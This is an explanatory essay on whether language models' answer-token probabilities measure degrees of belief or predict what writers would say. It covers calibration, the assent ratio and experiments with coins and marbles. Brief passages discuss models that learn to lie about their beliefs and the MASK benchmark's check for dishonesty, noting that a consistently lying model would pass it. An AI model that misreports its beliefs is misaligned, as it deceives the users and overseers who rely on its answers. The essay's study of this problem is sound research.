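# Token probabilities in language models: degrees of belief or predictions of what a writer would say

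## What an answer token's probability is, and the two readings of it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their replies one piece at a time by drawing from those probabilities. Researchers also use the probabilities directly, by asking a model a question and looking at the probability it assigns to each answer. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what these answer probabilities measure.

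Suppose a user gives a model the text "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Answer:" and the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.8 to "No". (A real model would also give other replies a little probability.) The capital is Canberra, but many people think it is Sydney, which is bigger and better known.

On the credence reading, named after the philosophers' word for a degree of belief, 0.2 is how strongly the model believes that Sydney is the capital. On the writer reading, 0.2 is the model's estimate of the share of writers who would put "Yes" next in such a text. If the writer reading is right, a model could contain the information that Canberra is the capital and still put 0.2 on "Yes", because training has also captured how often people make the mistake.

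In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) defend a version of the credence reading. They define a model's credence in a claim by weighing its affirmative replies against its negative ones. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that token probabilities reflect what people write and what a responder would choose to answer, and that we should not treat them as probabilities of events in the world.

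### Tokens and log loss

Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. As Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a last step turns the scores into next-token probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. To write text, the program draws a token according to its probability, adds it to the input and runs the network again. After "Who directed Fight Club?" it may draw "David", and on the next pass "Fincher".

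The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. It is hard to put a single figure on such an answer because it can be worded in several ways. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" mean the same thing, but each has its own probability. Researchers therefore like to use questions that a single token can answer, such as yes-or-no, true-or-false or lettered multiple-choice questions.

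Training compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next in existing text. The penalty, called the log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8, 1.61 for 0.2, and 4.61 for 0.01. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average penalty.

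Now suppose that of every 100 authors who wrote the Sydney question in this form, 20 went on with "Yes" and 80 with "No". If the model puts q on "Yes" and the rest on "No", its average loss is

L(q) = −[0.2 ln q + 0.8 ln(1 − q)].

The slope of this curve is −0.2/q + 0.8/(1 − q), which is negative below q = 0.2, zero at 0.2 and positive above it. The loss is therefore lowest at q = 0.2, where it is 0.50. It is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.93 at q = 0.01, even though 0.01 is much closer to the probability that "Yes" is the correct answer about Australia. A model would therefore do worse in training if it gave "Yes" the probability that the answer is true instead of the probability that "Yes" comes next in the text.

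In general, log loss is lowest on average if and only if the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). For a language model, these are the probabilities of each continuation given the text before it. Training therefore aims at the frequency of words in text, which need not match the frequency of things in the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

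This account needs two qualifications. First, the exact question may occur in the training text only a handful of times or never, so there is usually no tally to copy. The network has to generalise from similar passages, and the 20 in 100 is a proportion in an imagined supply of such texts. Second, the truth still affects the probability, because most people who write an answer to a geography question know the answer, and a network that has captured some geography will predict what they write better than one that hasn't. The arithmetic fixes what the number should be if training succeeded completely, but it leaves open what sort of internal state produces the number. That open question is one of the places where someone can still defend the credence reading.

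### Credence

Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, defines credences as numerical degrees of confidence, by convention on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences are traditionally linked to action. In a toy example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, it is acceptable for someone with credence 0.2 in a claim to pay $20 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true. Philosophers once tried to define credence by such bets. Titelbaum reports that they now tend to treat betting as one aspect of a mental state that is also tied to a person's other beliefs, desires and decisions.

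A credence is different from a belief about a chance. Someone who has examined a coin carefully and is nearly certain that it is fair may have a credence of 0.99 that the chance of heads is one half, and a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads. A person can also be 0.2 confident that Sydney is Australia's capital, even though no chance is involved. Hofweber and colleagues similarly point out that believing with credence 99% that Paris is in France is not the same as believing that there is a 99% chance that it is. On the usual view, the number measures how confident a person is and is not part of what she believes. Titelbaum notes that children can be more or less sure of things without having any concept of probability. A few philosophers disagree and hold that a credence is a belief about a probability.

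A language model's stated probabilities are easy to confuse with its token probabilities. If a model writes "there is a 20% chance that Sydney is the capital", the 20% is a stated probability because it is part of the sentence. If the model is instead asked whether Sydney is the capital and assigns a probability of 0.2 to the token "Yes", that number doesn't appear in any sentence. On the credence reading, it is the model's degree of belief that Sydney is the capital.

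The 0.2 could also be called a degree of confidence on the writer reading, but only confidence that the next token will be "Yes". Keeling and Street observe that if researchers attributed only this kind of confidence to models, their talk of confidence would be harmless shorthand for token probabilities. But researchers also attribute to models confidence about film directors and the validity of arguments, and Keeling and Street conclude that the researchers generally mean this literally. The dispute between the readings is largely over whether one can legitimately infer a claim about the world from a claim about the next word.

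### Calibration

A set of confidence figures is calibrated if, for every value of p, the proportion of correct answers among those given with confidence p is p. In an example from Guo and colleagues, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions. It puts 0.9 on its favoured answer for five of them and 0.6 for the other five, and three answers in each group are right. The answers at 0.6 are calibrated, since three out of five is 0.6, but the answers at 0.9 are overconfident by 0.3. A reliability diagram plots confidence along the bottom and the share of correct answers up the side, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model's point at 0.6 is on the diagonal, and its point at 0.9 is well below it.

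Expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one figure. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group of answers weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|.

Here that is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Real confidences don't fall into two groups, so researchers sort them into bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with the same number of predictions in each, so errors from different papers are not strictly comparable. The measure also needs far more than ten answers, because with so few, one more right answer in the overconfident group would raise its accuracy by 0.2.

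A model can be well calibrated without knowing the answers. If half the answers in a test are "Yes", a model that puts 0.5 on "Yes" for every question has a calibration error of zero, though its probabilities don't show which answers are "Yes". Calibration also depends on which answers count as right, and that is decided by an answer key that somebody wrote. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain that they ask their models whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)".

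The Sydney case shows that the same probability can be calibrated to text and miscalibrated to the truth. Suppose that on every question in a test, 20 in 100 authors make a popular mistake and the rest answer correctly. A model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 exactly matches how often authors give it. Scored against the answer key, the model is right on every question but only 0.8 confident, so it is underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.2.

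When the text mostly gives correct answers, the two standards are close, and meeting either one tends to lower log loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60% of them. It could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its favoured answers, and they argue that training should make such an easy improvement. This tends to happen but is not guaranteed. Guo and colleagues found image classifiers, trained with the same loss, whose confidence on new pictures was well above their accuracy.

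### Base models and post-training

Everything so far concerns a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token of existing text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as learning the distribution of language in a large body of text, which "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". The assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training, which changes what the arithmetic above can show.

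Post-training usually includes a stage in which developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model on them, again with log loss. The calculation still holds, but the frequency is now that of words in a hand-picked set of responses. On the writer reading, the model now predicts what the sort of helpful answerer the developers had in mind would say.

Developers then commonly train by reward. People rate replies, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. Wagner and Abend point out that this reward is given to a single reply, not to a distribution over replies. If "No" gets a higher reward than "Yes", the model maximizes its average reward by putting all the probability on "No", even if the case for "No" is only slightly better. In practice, developers add a penalty for straying too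 far from the earlier model, which limits this shift to some degree. But unlike log loss, the reward itself has no term whose optimum is at 0.8.

Reward training complicates the credence reading. Hofweber and colleagues think that a model trained only to predict text does not in general have beliefs, because its training fits its internal states to the text and not to the truth. They allow that a model might come to have beliefs if its later training rewards truthfulness. If they are right, the models with the strongest case for having beliefs are those whose token probabilities no longer track frequencies. That link to frequency had made the probabilities look like well-calibrated degrees of belief.

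### Why the reading matters

People already treat an answer token's probability as a confidence score. Keeling and Street say that researchers commonly attribute credences to language models when evaluating them, and one standard technique is to read the probability of a token such as "True". The alternatives are to ask the model for a percentage, or to ask it the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. Some motives are practical, such as warning users not to rely on doubtful answers. Kadavath and colleagues have a larger aim, to train honest systems, which they hold must be able to evaluate their confidence in their own knowledge accurately.

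The 0.2 on "Yes" is too high if it is meant as confidence in a falsehood, but it could be too high for different reasons. The model may have poor information about Australia, in which case more or better training text should lower the number. Or the model may have the information, and the number may be a forecast of what people who lack it would say. In that case, a prompt that looks like a page from a geography textbook might change the number, even though it adds no fact about Australia.

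Another possibility is that an answer token's probability was never meant to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. Wagner and Abend argue that a question-answering model meant to give the best answer should put nearly all its probability on that answer, even when the answer has only a moderate chance of being correct. On their account, researchers should expect the overconfidence they keep finding, and calling it a failure of calibration is a category error. Wagner and Abend advise anyone who wants a probability for an event to have the model write one out, and to judge the model on that.

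## The case for reading the probability as a degree of belief

The credence reading requires a rule for turning token probabilities into a number for a claim. It also requires a reason to think that the model has beliefs, because a model without beliefs can't have degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues offer an argument for each, and a reader could accept one and reject the other.

### The assent ratio

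A next-token probability belongs to a token, while a credence belongs to a proposition, which usually takes a whole sentence to express. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by means of a question. Take any claim p, give the model the text "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probability of "Yes". On a first attempt, the model's credence in p, written cr(p), is

cr(p) = P(Yes | Is it the case that p?),

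where the bar means "given". The idea is that the more confident the model is in p, the more probable a "Yes" should be, other things being equal. The rule covers any claim that one can ask about, and it uses only numbers that the model computes anyway.

Suppose that p is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and that after the question a model puts 0.48 on "Yes", 0.06 on "Yeah", 0.18 on "No" and 0.28 on evasions such as "I can't discuss that". (These figures are invented, and a real model would spread its probability over many more replies.) The first formula gives a credence of 0.48, which implies that the model slightly doubts that Canberra is the capital, even though it is three times as likely to agree as to disagree (0.54 against 0.18).

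Part of the trouble is that "Yes" is only one way to agree. Hofweber and colleagues therefore collect all the assenting replies in a set AS, which includes "Yeah", "Sure" and longer phrases, and add up their probabilities:

as(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), summed over every reply s in AS.

This raises the figure to 0.54. A researcher could avoid the sum by adding "Answer yes or no" to the question, or by removing every token except "yes" and "no" from the output and rescaling their probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues prefer the sum because adding an instruction changes the text that the model is continuing, and restricting the output changes the model. They want a rule that applies to any model as it stands.

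The figure of 0.54 is still too low, since more than a quarter of the probability goes to replies that have nothing to do with whether the model accepts p. The second repair needs the dissenting replies, such as "No" and "Never", which form the set DS:

ds(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), summed over every reply s in DS.

The credence is then the share of assent in assent and dissent together:

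cr(p) = as(p) ÷ [as(p) + ds(p)].

This is the assent ratio, here 0.54 ÷ 0.72 = 0.75. Suppose further training makes the model evade the question twice as often, and all its other replies shrink in proportion. The probability of "Yes" falls from 0.48 to 0.29, but the ratio is still 0.75, as it should be, because a model's reluctance to discuss a subject doesn't lower its credence.

Hofweber and colleagues also allow the Yes-No approximation, which counts only "Yes" and "No". It gives 0.48 ÷ 0.66 = 0.73, close to the full ratio because this model seldom outputs "Yeah". For a real model, the difference between the two would have to be measured.

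They don't list the two sets in full, and they admit that what counts as assent may depend on the question. A list with both "Yes" and "Yes, indeed" would count some replies twice, because the probability of "Yes" as the next token already covers every reply that begins with "Yes". The probability of "No" also covers replies that begin with "No doubt", which are assents.

The division also discards information. A model that puts 0.02 on "Yes", 0.01 on "No" and 0.97 on "I don't know" has an assent ratio of 0.67, the same as a model that puts 0.67 on "Yes" and 0.33 on "No". Most people would say that the first model has little or no view on the matter.

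### Surface-form competition

Researchers already knew from multiple-choice tests that the probabilities of different wordings need to be added up. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named the problem. One of its examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A person would choose from the listed options, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string. "Bathtub", which isn't listed, takes a large share because it is a much more common word. The listed wording can therefore have a low probability even when the idea it expresses has a high one. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but preferred "Canada" when "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A."

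"Surface Form Competition" (Holtzman et al., 2021) uses COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, to test how much of the models' trouble came from wording. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave the wrong answer, "it was crowded", the higher probability. The paper then reverses the item and compares the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was crowded so". Both options now lead to the same words, so no synonym can take probability from either, and GPT-3 favoured the right one. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the answer's log probability from about −16 to about −20 in the original version, but the log probability stayed at about −12 in the reversed version.

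Holtzman and colleagues conclude that raw probability does worse than their corrected score mainly because different wordings compete. The corrected score divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a bare cue such as "because". Their results on the whole test support this conclusion less clearly than the bar example does. Reversing the items raised the accuracy of raw probability in four of eight models, lowered it in three and left one unchanged. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the corrected score reached 89.2% on the original items. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Wordings do compete, but the test doesn't show how much of the error this explains.

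A later paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), measures this loss by adding up the probability on unlisted wordings that mean the same as one of the options. With "Yes" and "No" as the options in the Canberra example, the loss is 0.06, all of it from "Yeah". According to the paper, such losses can't change which option wins if the total probability on unlisted replies is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The Canberra example narrowly fails this condition, with 0.34 on unlisted replies and a gap of 0.30, so one has to check what those replies mean. Meeting the condition is enough for someone who only wants the model's best answer, but not for someone who wants a credence, because the size of the number matters as well as the order.

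The writer reading easily explains the competition between wordings, since writers use "bathtub" more often than "whirlpool bath". A believer's confidence, however, shouldn't drop because a synonym is popular. Adding up the probabilities of the wordings is meant to remove the effect of word popularity. The result could still be a forecast, though, so the formulas don't settle which reading is right. Someone who holds the writer reading can accept the assent ratio and take 0.75 as the model's estimate of the share of writers who would agree, among those who would either agree or disagree.

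### Hedged replies and revealed belief

"I am quite sure that p" looks like a way of assenting to p, but Hofweber and colleagues leave out such replies, along with "It is doubtful" and the like, when they determine a model's credence. They want to be able to ask whether a model's hedges match its credence. A model that says it is certain should have a very high credence, but testing this would be partly circular if the phrase "I am certain" helped to set the credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", where the first half is an assent and the second is the model's comment on its own state.

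The assent ratio keeps the two questions separate, but it ignores hedged replies. Suppose a model puts 0.3 on "Yes", 0.1 on "No" and 0.6 on "Probably not". Its assent ratio is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, though most of its probability is on a reply that leans against the claim. Keeling and Street consider the same ratio and reject it because it excludes words like "probably".

The definition also does not require a model's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat that as a requirement of rationality, which a model could fail to meet and still have credences.

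Hofweber and colleagues call what the ratio measures revealed belief, because it comes from how a model responds to questions. They say the measure won't work for models that have developed the ability to lie, that is, to assert something contrary to what they believe. If such a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia but is disposed to deny it, the ratio will be low even though the credence is high. Detecting this would require knowing what the model believes independently of the text it produces, and they leave open whether anyone can know that.

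*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test meant to separate dishonesty from error, attributes a belief to a model only where its answers to several related questions agree. Larger models passed these checks more often. Consistent answers are better evidence of belief than a single "Yes", and researchers can compare a suspect answer with them. But the evidence still consists of replies, and a model that told the same lie in answer to every related question would pass.

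### Truth as the standard for a belief

Hofweber and colleagues reject the quick argument that language models have beliefs because they know a great deal and knowledge is a kind of belief. A person can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything. The tracks only carry information, and the same might be true of a language model's parameters.

They then grant, for the sake of argument, that some states inside a model represent the world, but not every representation is a belief. There is nothing wrong with someone falsely imagining that he is the head chef of a French restaurant, but if he believes it, his belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it gives him confidence in the kitchen. On this view, beliefs differ from other representations in that truth is their standard of correctness.

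A base model's states seem to have a different standard, since training fits them to text. Hofweber and colleagues extend the point to a model that builds an internal picture of the world in order to predict text. An inaccurate picture might be simpler and predict text more efficiently, in which case it would be false but not defective by the standard that shaped it. They therefore hold that base models don't in general have beliefs.

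Rewarding truthful answers in post-training can change this, because training then selects states partly for leading to true replies. Developers can also connect the model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it as a person's do, or train it from the start on text chosen for its truth. That text must be chosen deliberately, because text that merely happened to be true would not give the states the function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues claim only that such models "might well have beliefs", and they say it remains unclear exactly what a state needs in order to have truth as its standard.

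### Objections to the argument

The question depends largely on whether what training optimises determines what the resulting states are for. In a survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring, from the fact that a model's first training rewarded only prediction, that the model only predicts tokens. Hofweber and colleagues don't commit the fallacy in this simple form, since they allow for internal pictures of the world and for later training. But they do take the training target to settle the standard for a base model's states, and similar reasoning causes problems when applied to people. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce, but it doesn't follow that a false belief meets the standard for beliefs if it helps someone reproduce.

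Millière and Buckner describe theories on which a state's function is whatever a selection process picked it for, and training is a selection process. If a state in a base model improves its predictions because it tracks which city is each country's capital, training may have picked it for tracking capitals. A state that tracks them wrongly would then be failing at its function. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that accuracy is only a means here, and that training would keep a false state if it led to better predictions. The disagreement is about whether a standard that serves a further goal is still a standard. For human beliefs it seems to be, so the exclusion of base models is less secure than Hofweber and colleagues' argument suggests. They do have some support, since Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin for the view that next-token prediction can't give a model's states a function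 concerning the world.

There is also support for reading a tuned model's probabilities as degrees of belief. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that tuning on human preferences can select internal states for their contribution to factually accurate answers. Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise the main difficulty, which is that raters can reward only what they take to be true. If all the raters thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would mark down a model that answered "No" when asked whether it was, and training would select against the state that represented the facts correctly. The standard would then be the raters' opinion, which is closer to reading the probabilities as predictions of what a writer would say, with raters in place of writers.

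One answer is that people are in a similar position. Children learn geography from teachers who reward what the teachers believe, and nobody concludes that the children's beliefs aim only at agreement with teachers. A developer who asks raters to reward truth also intends the model to be truthful, and Millière and Buckner mention that designers' intentions might give some artificial systems their functions. On that view, the raters' mistake about Sydney is a fault in the training, and truth is still the standard. This reply seems fair, but raters also reward answers for being helpful, brief or elegant, and Hofweber and colleagues don't say how large a part truth must play.

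The other two routes are less certain. Mollo and Millière's argument implies that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world, because what matters is what training selected them for. The requirement that training text be chosen for its truth also has an odd consequence. Suppose one company chooses its text this way, another ends up with exactly the same text by accident, and both train identical networks in identical ways. The two models will have the same parameters and give the same probabilities after every prompt, but only the first could have beliefs on these grounds. Accounts based on function often have consequences like this, since a thing's function depends on its history. But knowing which company made a model would not help someone decide how far to rely on its probability of 0.75.

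### From having a belief to how strong it is

Some arguments that language models have beliefs don't depend on standards of correctness. Millière and Buckner describe Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's view that people reliably recognise when someone answers a question, that language models plainly answer questions, and that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, treat it as a degree of belief, and test whether it predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. They find that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs and that, in general, these predictions work better for more capable models.

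This is good evidence that something inside these models does a job that a credence would do, but it doesn't show that the assent ratio is what does it. It is also compatible with the writer reading, because a single consistent writer's answers could also be predicted from one number, and a model that forecast such a writer would show the same pattern.

To get from belief to strength of belief, Hofweber and colleagues rely mainly on the idea that more confidence naturally goes with a more probable "Yes". If this is right, the ratio orders beliefs by confidence, but it needn't equal the degree of belief. The square of the ratio would rise with confidence just as reliably, and it would put the model's credence about Canberra at 0.56. Human assent doesn't justify equating the two either, since someone who is 75% sure that Canberra is the capital will probably say "yes" every time she is asked,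 not three times out of four.

They also say that stronger beliefs are harder to give up in the face of new evidence. That would be testable, since contrary evidence that makes a model drop claims with a ratio of 0.6 should not make it drop claims with a ratio of 0.95. But later in the paper they say it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model, so this part of their account of strength has no clear application.

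### Can a base model have credences without beliefs?

The assent ratio can be computed for any language model, including a base model. Hofweber and colleagues introduce it on the condition that "we can talk about belief in the model at all". But they later say that credences make sense for language models in general, and they refer to the credences of base models, though they argue that base models generally don't have beliefs.

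One way to make this consistent is to hold that credence doesn't require belief. *Belief* (MacFarlane 2023) describes radical Bayesians who think that belief is unnecessary once there is credence. MacFarlane himself thinks belief has a separate role, which is to keep track of what someone would accept as a reason. On either view, a being could have credences without beliefs. But this doesn't help Hofweber and colleagues much, because they hold credences to the same standard as beliefs, so a credence in a truth should be close to 1 and a credence in a falsehood close to 0. A base model that puts 0.2 on "Yes" after the question about Sydney, because 20 in 100 writers would say that, has done exactly what it was trained to do. If that shows that the state behind the number isn't a belief, it also shows that the state isn't a credence.

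Hofweber and colleagues would do better to say that the assent ratio is defined for every model but is a credence only in models whose states are held to a standard of truth. The credence reading would then be false of most base models, however well calibrated they are. It could still be true of tuned assistants, but the exception for lying also applies to them. A lie, as Hofweber and colleagues define it, must contradict a belief, so only a model with beliefs can lie. The assent ratio therefore measures belief only in a model that has been tuned enough to have beliefs and has not learned to misreport them.

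## The case for reading it as a prediction of what a writer would put

The writer reading treats the probability of "Yes" as an estimate of the share of writers who would put "Yes" next, and it doesn't require a language model to have beliefs. How close that share is to the probability that the claim is true depends on what the writers know and what they are trying to do. Wagner and Abend make the argument by separating three tasks that people often confuse, and then working out what an imagined writer would put in different situations.

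### Estimating text, choosing a reply and estimating an event

Distribution estimation means learning from samples how often each output follows a given input, as a base model does in training. Response prediction means giving a single output, which is scored on whether it is right. Target distribution estimation means using samples from one distribution to estimate a different one, such as estimating the chance of an event using only what people have written about such events.

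Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference with a coin that favours heads. They don't say by how much, so suppose it lands heads with probability 0.7, and 80 in 100 written reports of its tosses say "heads" because some people don't bother to report tails. The probability of "heads" is then 0.8 for a written report and 0.7 for a toss. Someone asked to guess an unseen toss should say "heads" every time, so the probability of "heads" as a reply is 1.

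That last figure looks overconfident, but it gives the most accurate guesses. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a guesser who always says "heads" is right 70% of the time. A guesser who says "heads" at random on 70% of occasions is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so matching the guesser's probabilities to the coin's would make the guesses less accurate.

A reader can easily work out the best reply from the coin's probabilities but can't recover those probabilities from the reply. If the model puts all its probability on "heads", the coin could land heads 70% of the time or 99%.

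A small change in the prompt can change the task. Wagner and Abend compare the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" with a prompt that quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next. After the bare fragment, a well-trained model should give "are" a probability that matches how often writers use it there. After the question, it should give "are" nearly all the probability if "are" is the most common continuation, because it is then the correct answer. Hu and Levy, who ran this comparison in 2023, had assumed that a perfect model would give the same probabilities both times. Wagner and Abend reply that the probabilities should differ, so the difference isn't a sign of a defect in the model.

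### A writer with beliefs and aims

To work out the right number for a prompt, Wagner and Abend imagine the person who would write the next words. The prompt sets up the ground, their term for the propositions that everyone involved can take for granted. The writer has beliefs about the world and desires, meaning general goals such as reporting accurately or guessing correctly. Together these lead to an intention to write something in particular.

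They treat a desire as a rule that turns beliefs into text. One rule might be "report what you saw", and another "name the likelier outcome". The prompt makes some rules more probable than others, and the probability of a piece of text is

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(rule | prompt) × P(the rule turns the writer's beliefs into this text),

summed over all the rules the writer might be following.

Suppose a prompt leaves it unclear whether the writer saw the result of tossing a coin that has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. If there is a 60% chance that she saw the result and is reporting it, and a 40% chance that she is guessing and wants to be right, so she writes "heads", a perfect predictor gives "heads" a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82. This is the probability that she writes "heads", averaged over the two kinds of writer she might be. Nobody in the example thinks the coin has an 82%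 chance of landing heads.

In the first of three situations Wagner and Abend consider, several wordings describe the same outcome. A writer might put "Heads" or "The coin landed on heads", and unless the prompt asks for one of them, the probabilities reflect how people usually express themselves. Adding up the probabilities of the wordings, as in the assent ratio, handles the easy cases, but Wagner and Abend doubt that this can be extended to strings like "probably heads", which don't clearly stand for one outcome.

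If a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and the writer saw the outcome and always reports it faithfully, "heads" should have a probability of 0.7, because she writes it exactly when the coin lands heads. A model's token probability would then equal the probability of the event, even though the model is only predicting text. The two no longer match if the writer is deceptive, sees badly or leaves out what she takes to be obvious.

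In the remaining situation, the writer hasn't seen the outcome. For the probability of "heads" to be 0.7, she must believe that the chance of heads is 0.7 and also choose her answer at random in that proportion. Wagner and Abend point out that choosing at random isn't rational for someone trying to be right. Such a writer says "heads" every time, so a model that predicts her perfectly gives "heads" a probability of 1.

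The same holds when no answer is more likely than not. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a certain economist was born on 22 March 1958, and less than a 5% chance for any other date. If she has to name a date and wants to be right, she will name that one every time. A perfect prediction of her answer would give that date a probability of 1, though she thinks it is probably wrong.

Real people are less consistent. Wagner and Abend note that humans tend to add randomness to their choices even when making predictions. A base model that has learned from human guessers might therefore give "heads" a probability between 0.7 and 1, and if everyone guessed in proportion to the odds, it would give 0.7. So the probability of a guess depends on the habits of guessers as well as on the coin, and need not be 1.

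### What models do with coins and marbles

Several experiments have compared token probabilities with the actual chances of events and often found them far apart. In *Certain but not Probable*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) told GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, both tuned assistants, to flip a coin and respond only with the result. Each gave "heads" a probability of about 1, and when the prompt mentioned a fair coin, the probabilities were 0.999 for GPT-4.1 and 0.998 for DeepSeek-Chat. In conversation, though, both models could give the correct odds for the study's scenarios.

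A probability of 1 for "heads" after an instruction to flip a coin is a problem for anyone who reads every token probability as the chance of an event. It is less of a problem for the assent ratio, because "heads" doesn't answer whether some claim is true, and Hofweber and colleagues could say that the number was never a credence. But the result doesn't follow straightforwardly from the writer reading either, since someone who flips a fair coin and reports the outcome writes "heads" half the time. To explain the 1, we have to suppose that the model predicts a writer who only pretends to flip the coin and names the usual answer. That is a reasonable guess about a chatbot, which has no coin, but the experiment doesn't test it.

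A study with marbles raises a similar difficulty. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about someone taking a marble blindly from a bag, and measured the probability of each colour as the next word. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o put 99.7% on "red", although the chance of drawing red is about 50%. They assume that the model's probability should match the chance of drawing that colour.

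Wagner and Abend's argument gives a reason to question that assumption, since 99.7% is close to what someone who wanted to guess right would produce. But the sentence is a story about a marble that has already come out of the bag, and the narrator presumably knows its colour. A faithful narrator would write "red" about half the time, so the writer reading implies the same probability that Lovering and colleagues expected. Lovering and colleagues also told the tuned models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text. And GPT-4o-mini often favoured whichever colour came first in the sentence, even when there were fewer marbles of that colour, which is neither a good guess nor a sensible degree of belief.

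The choice between estimating and guessing also affects how one reads *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models revise their estimates as evidence comes in. *BayesBench* showed models 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After each stretch of flips, it gave the instruction "Predict the next flip" and took the probability of heads as the model's estimate of the coin's bias. An ideal statistician would give the same number for both. Smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, while larger ones often pushed the probability towards 0 or 1. *BayesBench* counts the larger models' behavior as overconfidence, which is correct if the probability is an estimate of the bias. But the instruction asks for a prediction, and the best prediction for a 75% coin is heads every time. Some of the larger models' error could therefore be good guessing, and finding out would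 require asking them for the bias in some other way.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models often start with a skewed expectation about a coin, but broadly follow the rules of probability as sample flips accumulate in the prompt. The sample flips also had more influence than an explicit statement of the coin's bias. The writer reading can explain this, since a list of flips looks like somebody's record and the model would be predicting what that person would write next. But someone with beliefs about the coin should also respond to the evidence this way, so the finding is compatible with both readings.

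### From the writer's answer to the truth of the claim

The coin example shows that the probability of a reply and the probability of an event can differ. A short formula gives the size of the difference for any claim. Wagner and Abend don't give this formula, but it follows from the law of total probability, under which the probability of something is the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it can happen.

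Take a claim p, and suppose that the writer will either affirm it or not. Let c be the probability that p is true, h the chance that the writer affirms p if it is true, and f the chance that she affirms it if it is false. She can affirm p in two ways. Either p is true and she affirms it, which has probability c·h, or p is false and she affirms it anyway, which has probability (1 − c)·f. The probability q that she affirms p is therefore

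q = c·h + (1 − c)·f.

Leaving aside the different ways of saying yes, a perfectly trained model puts probability q on "Yes" under the writer reading and c under the credence reading.

If the writer always knows whether p is true and always says so, then h = 1 and f = 0. With c = 0.9, q is also 0.9, so we can't tell from the number which reading is right.

Suppose the writer is an ordinary person who affirms p 70% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. With c still at 0.9, q = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67. Someone who took q for a degree of belief would think the model was far less sure than it is. With this writer, q could not exceed 0.7 even if c were 1.

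A popular error has the opposite effect. Let p be a widely believed claim that is almost certainly false, with c = 0.05. Suppose 90% of writers would affirm it if it were true and 60% would affirm it if it were false. The model then puts a probability of q = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.615 on "Yes", although the claim has only a 5% chance of being true.

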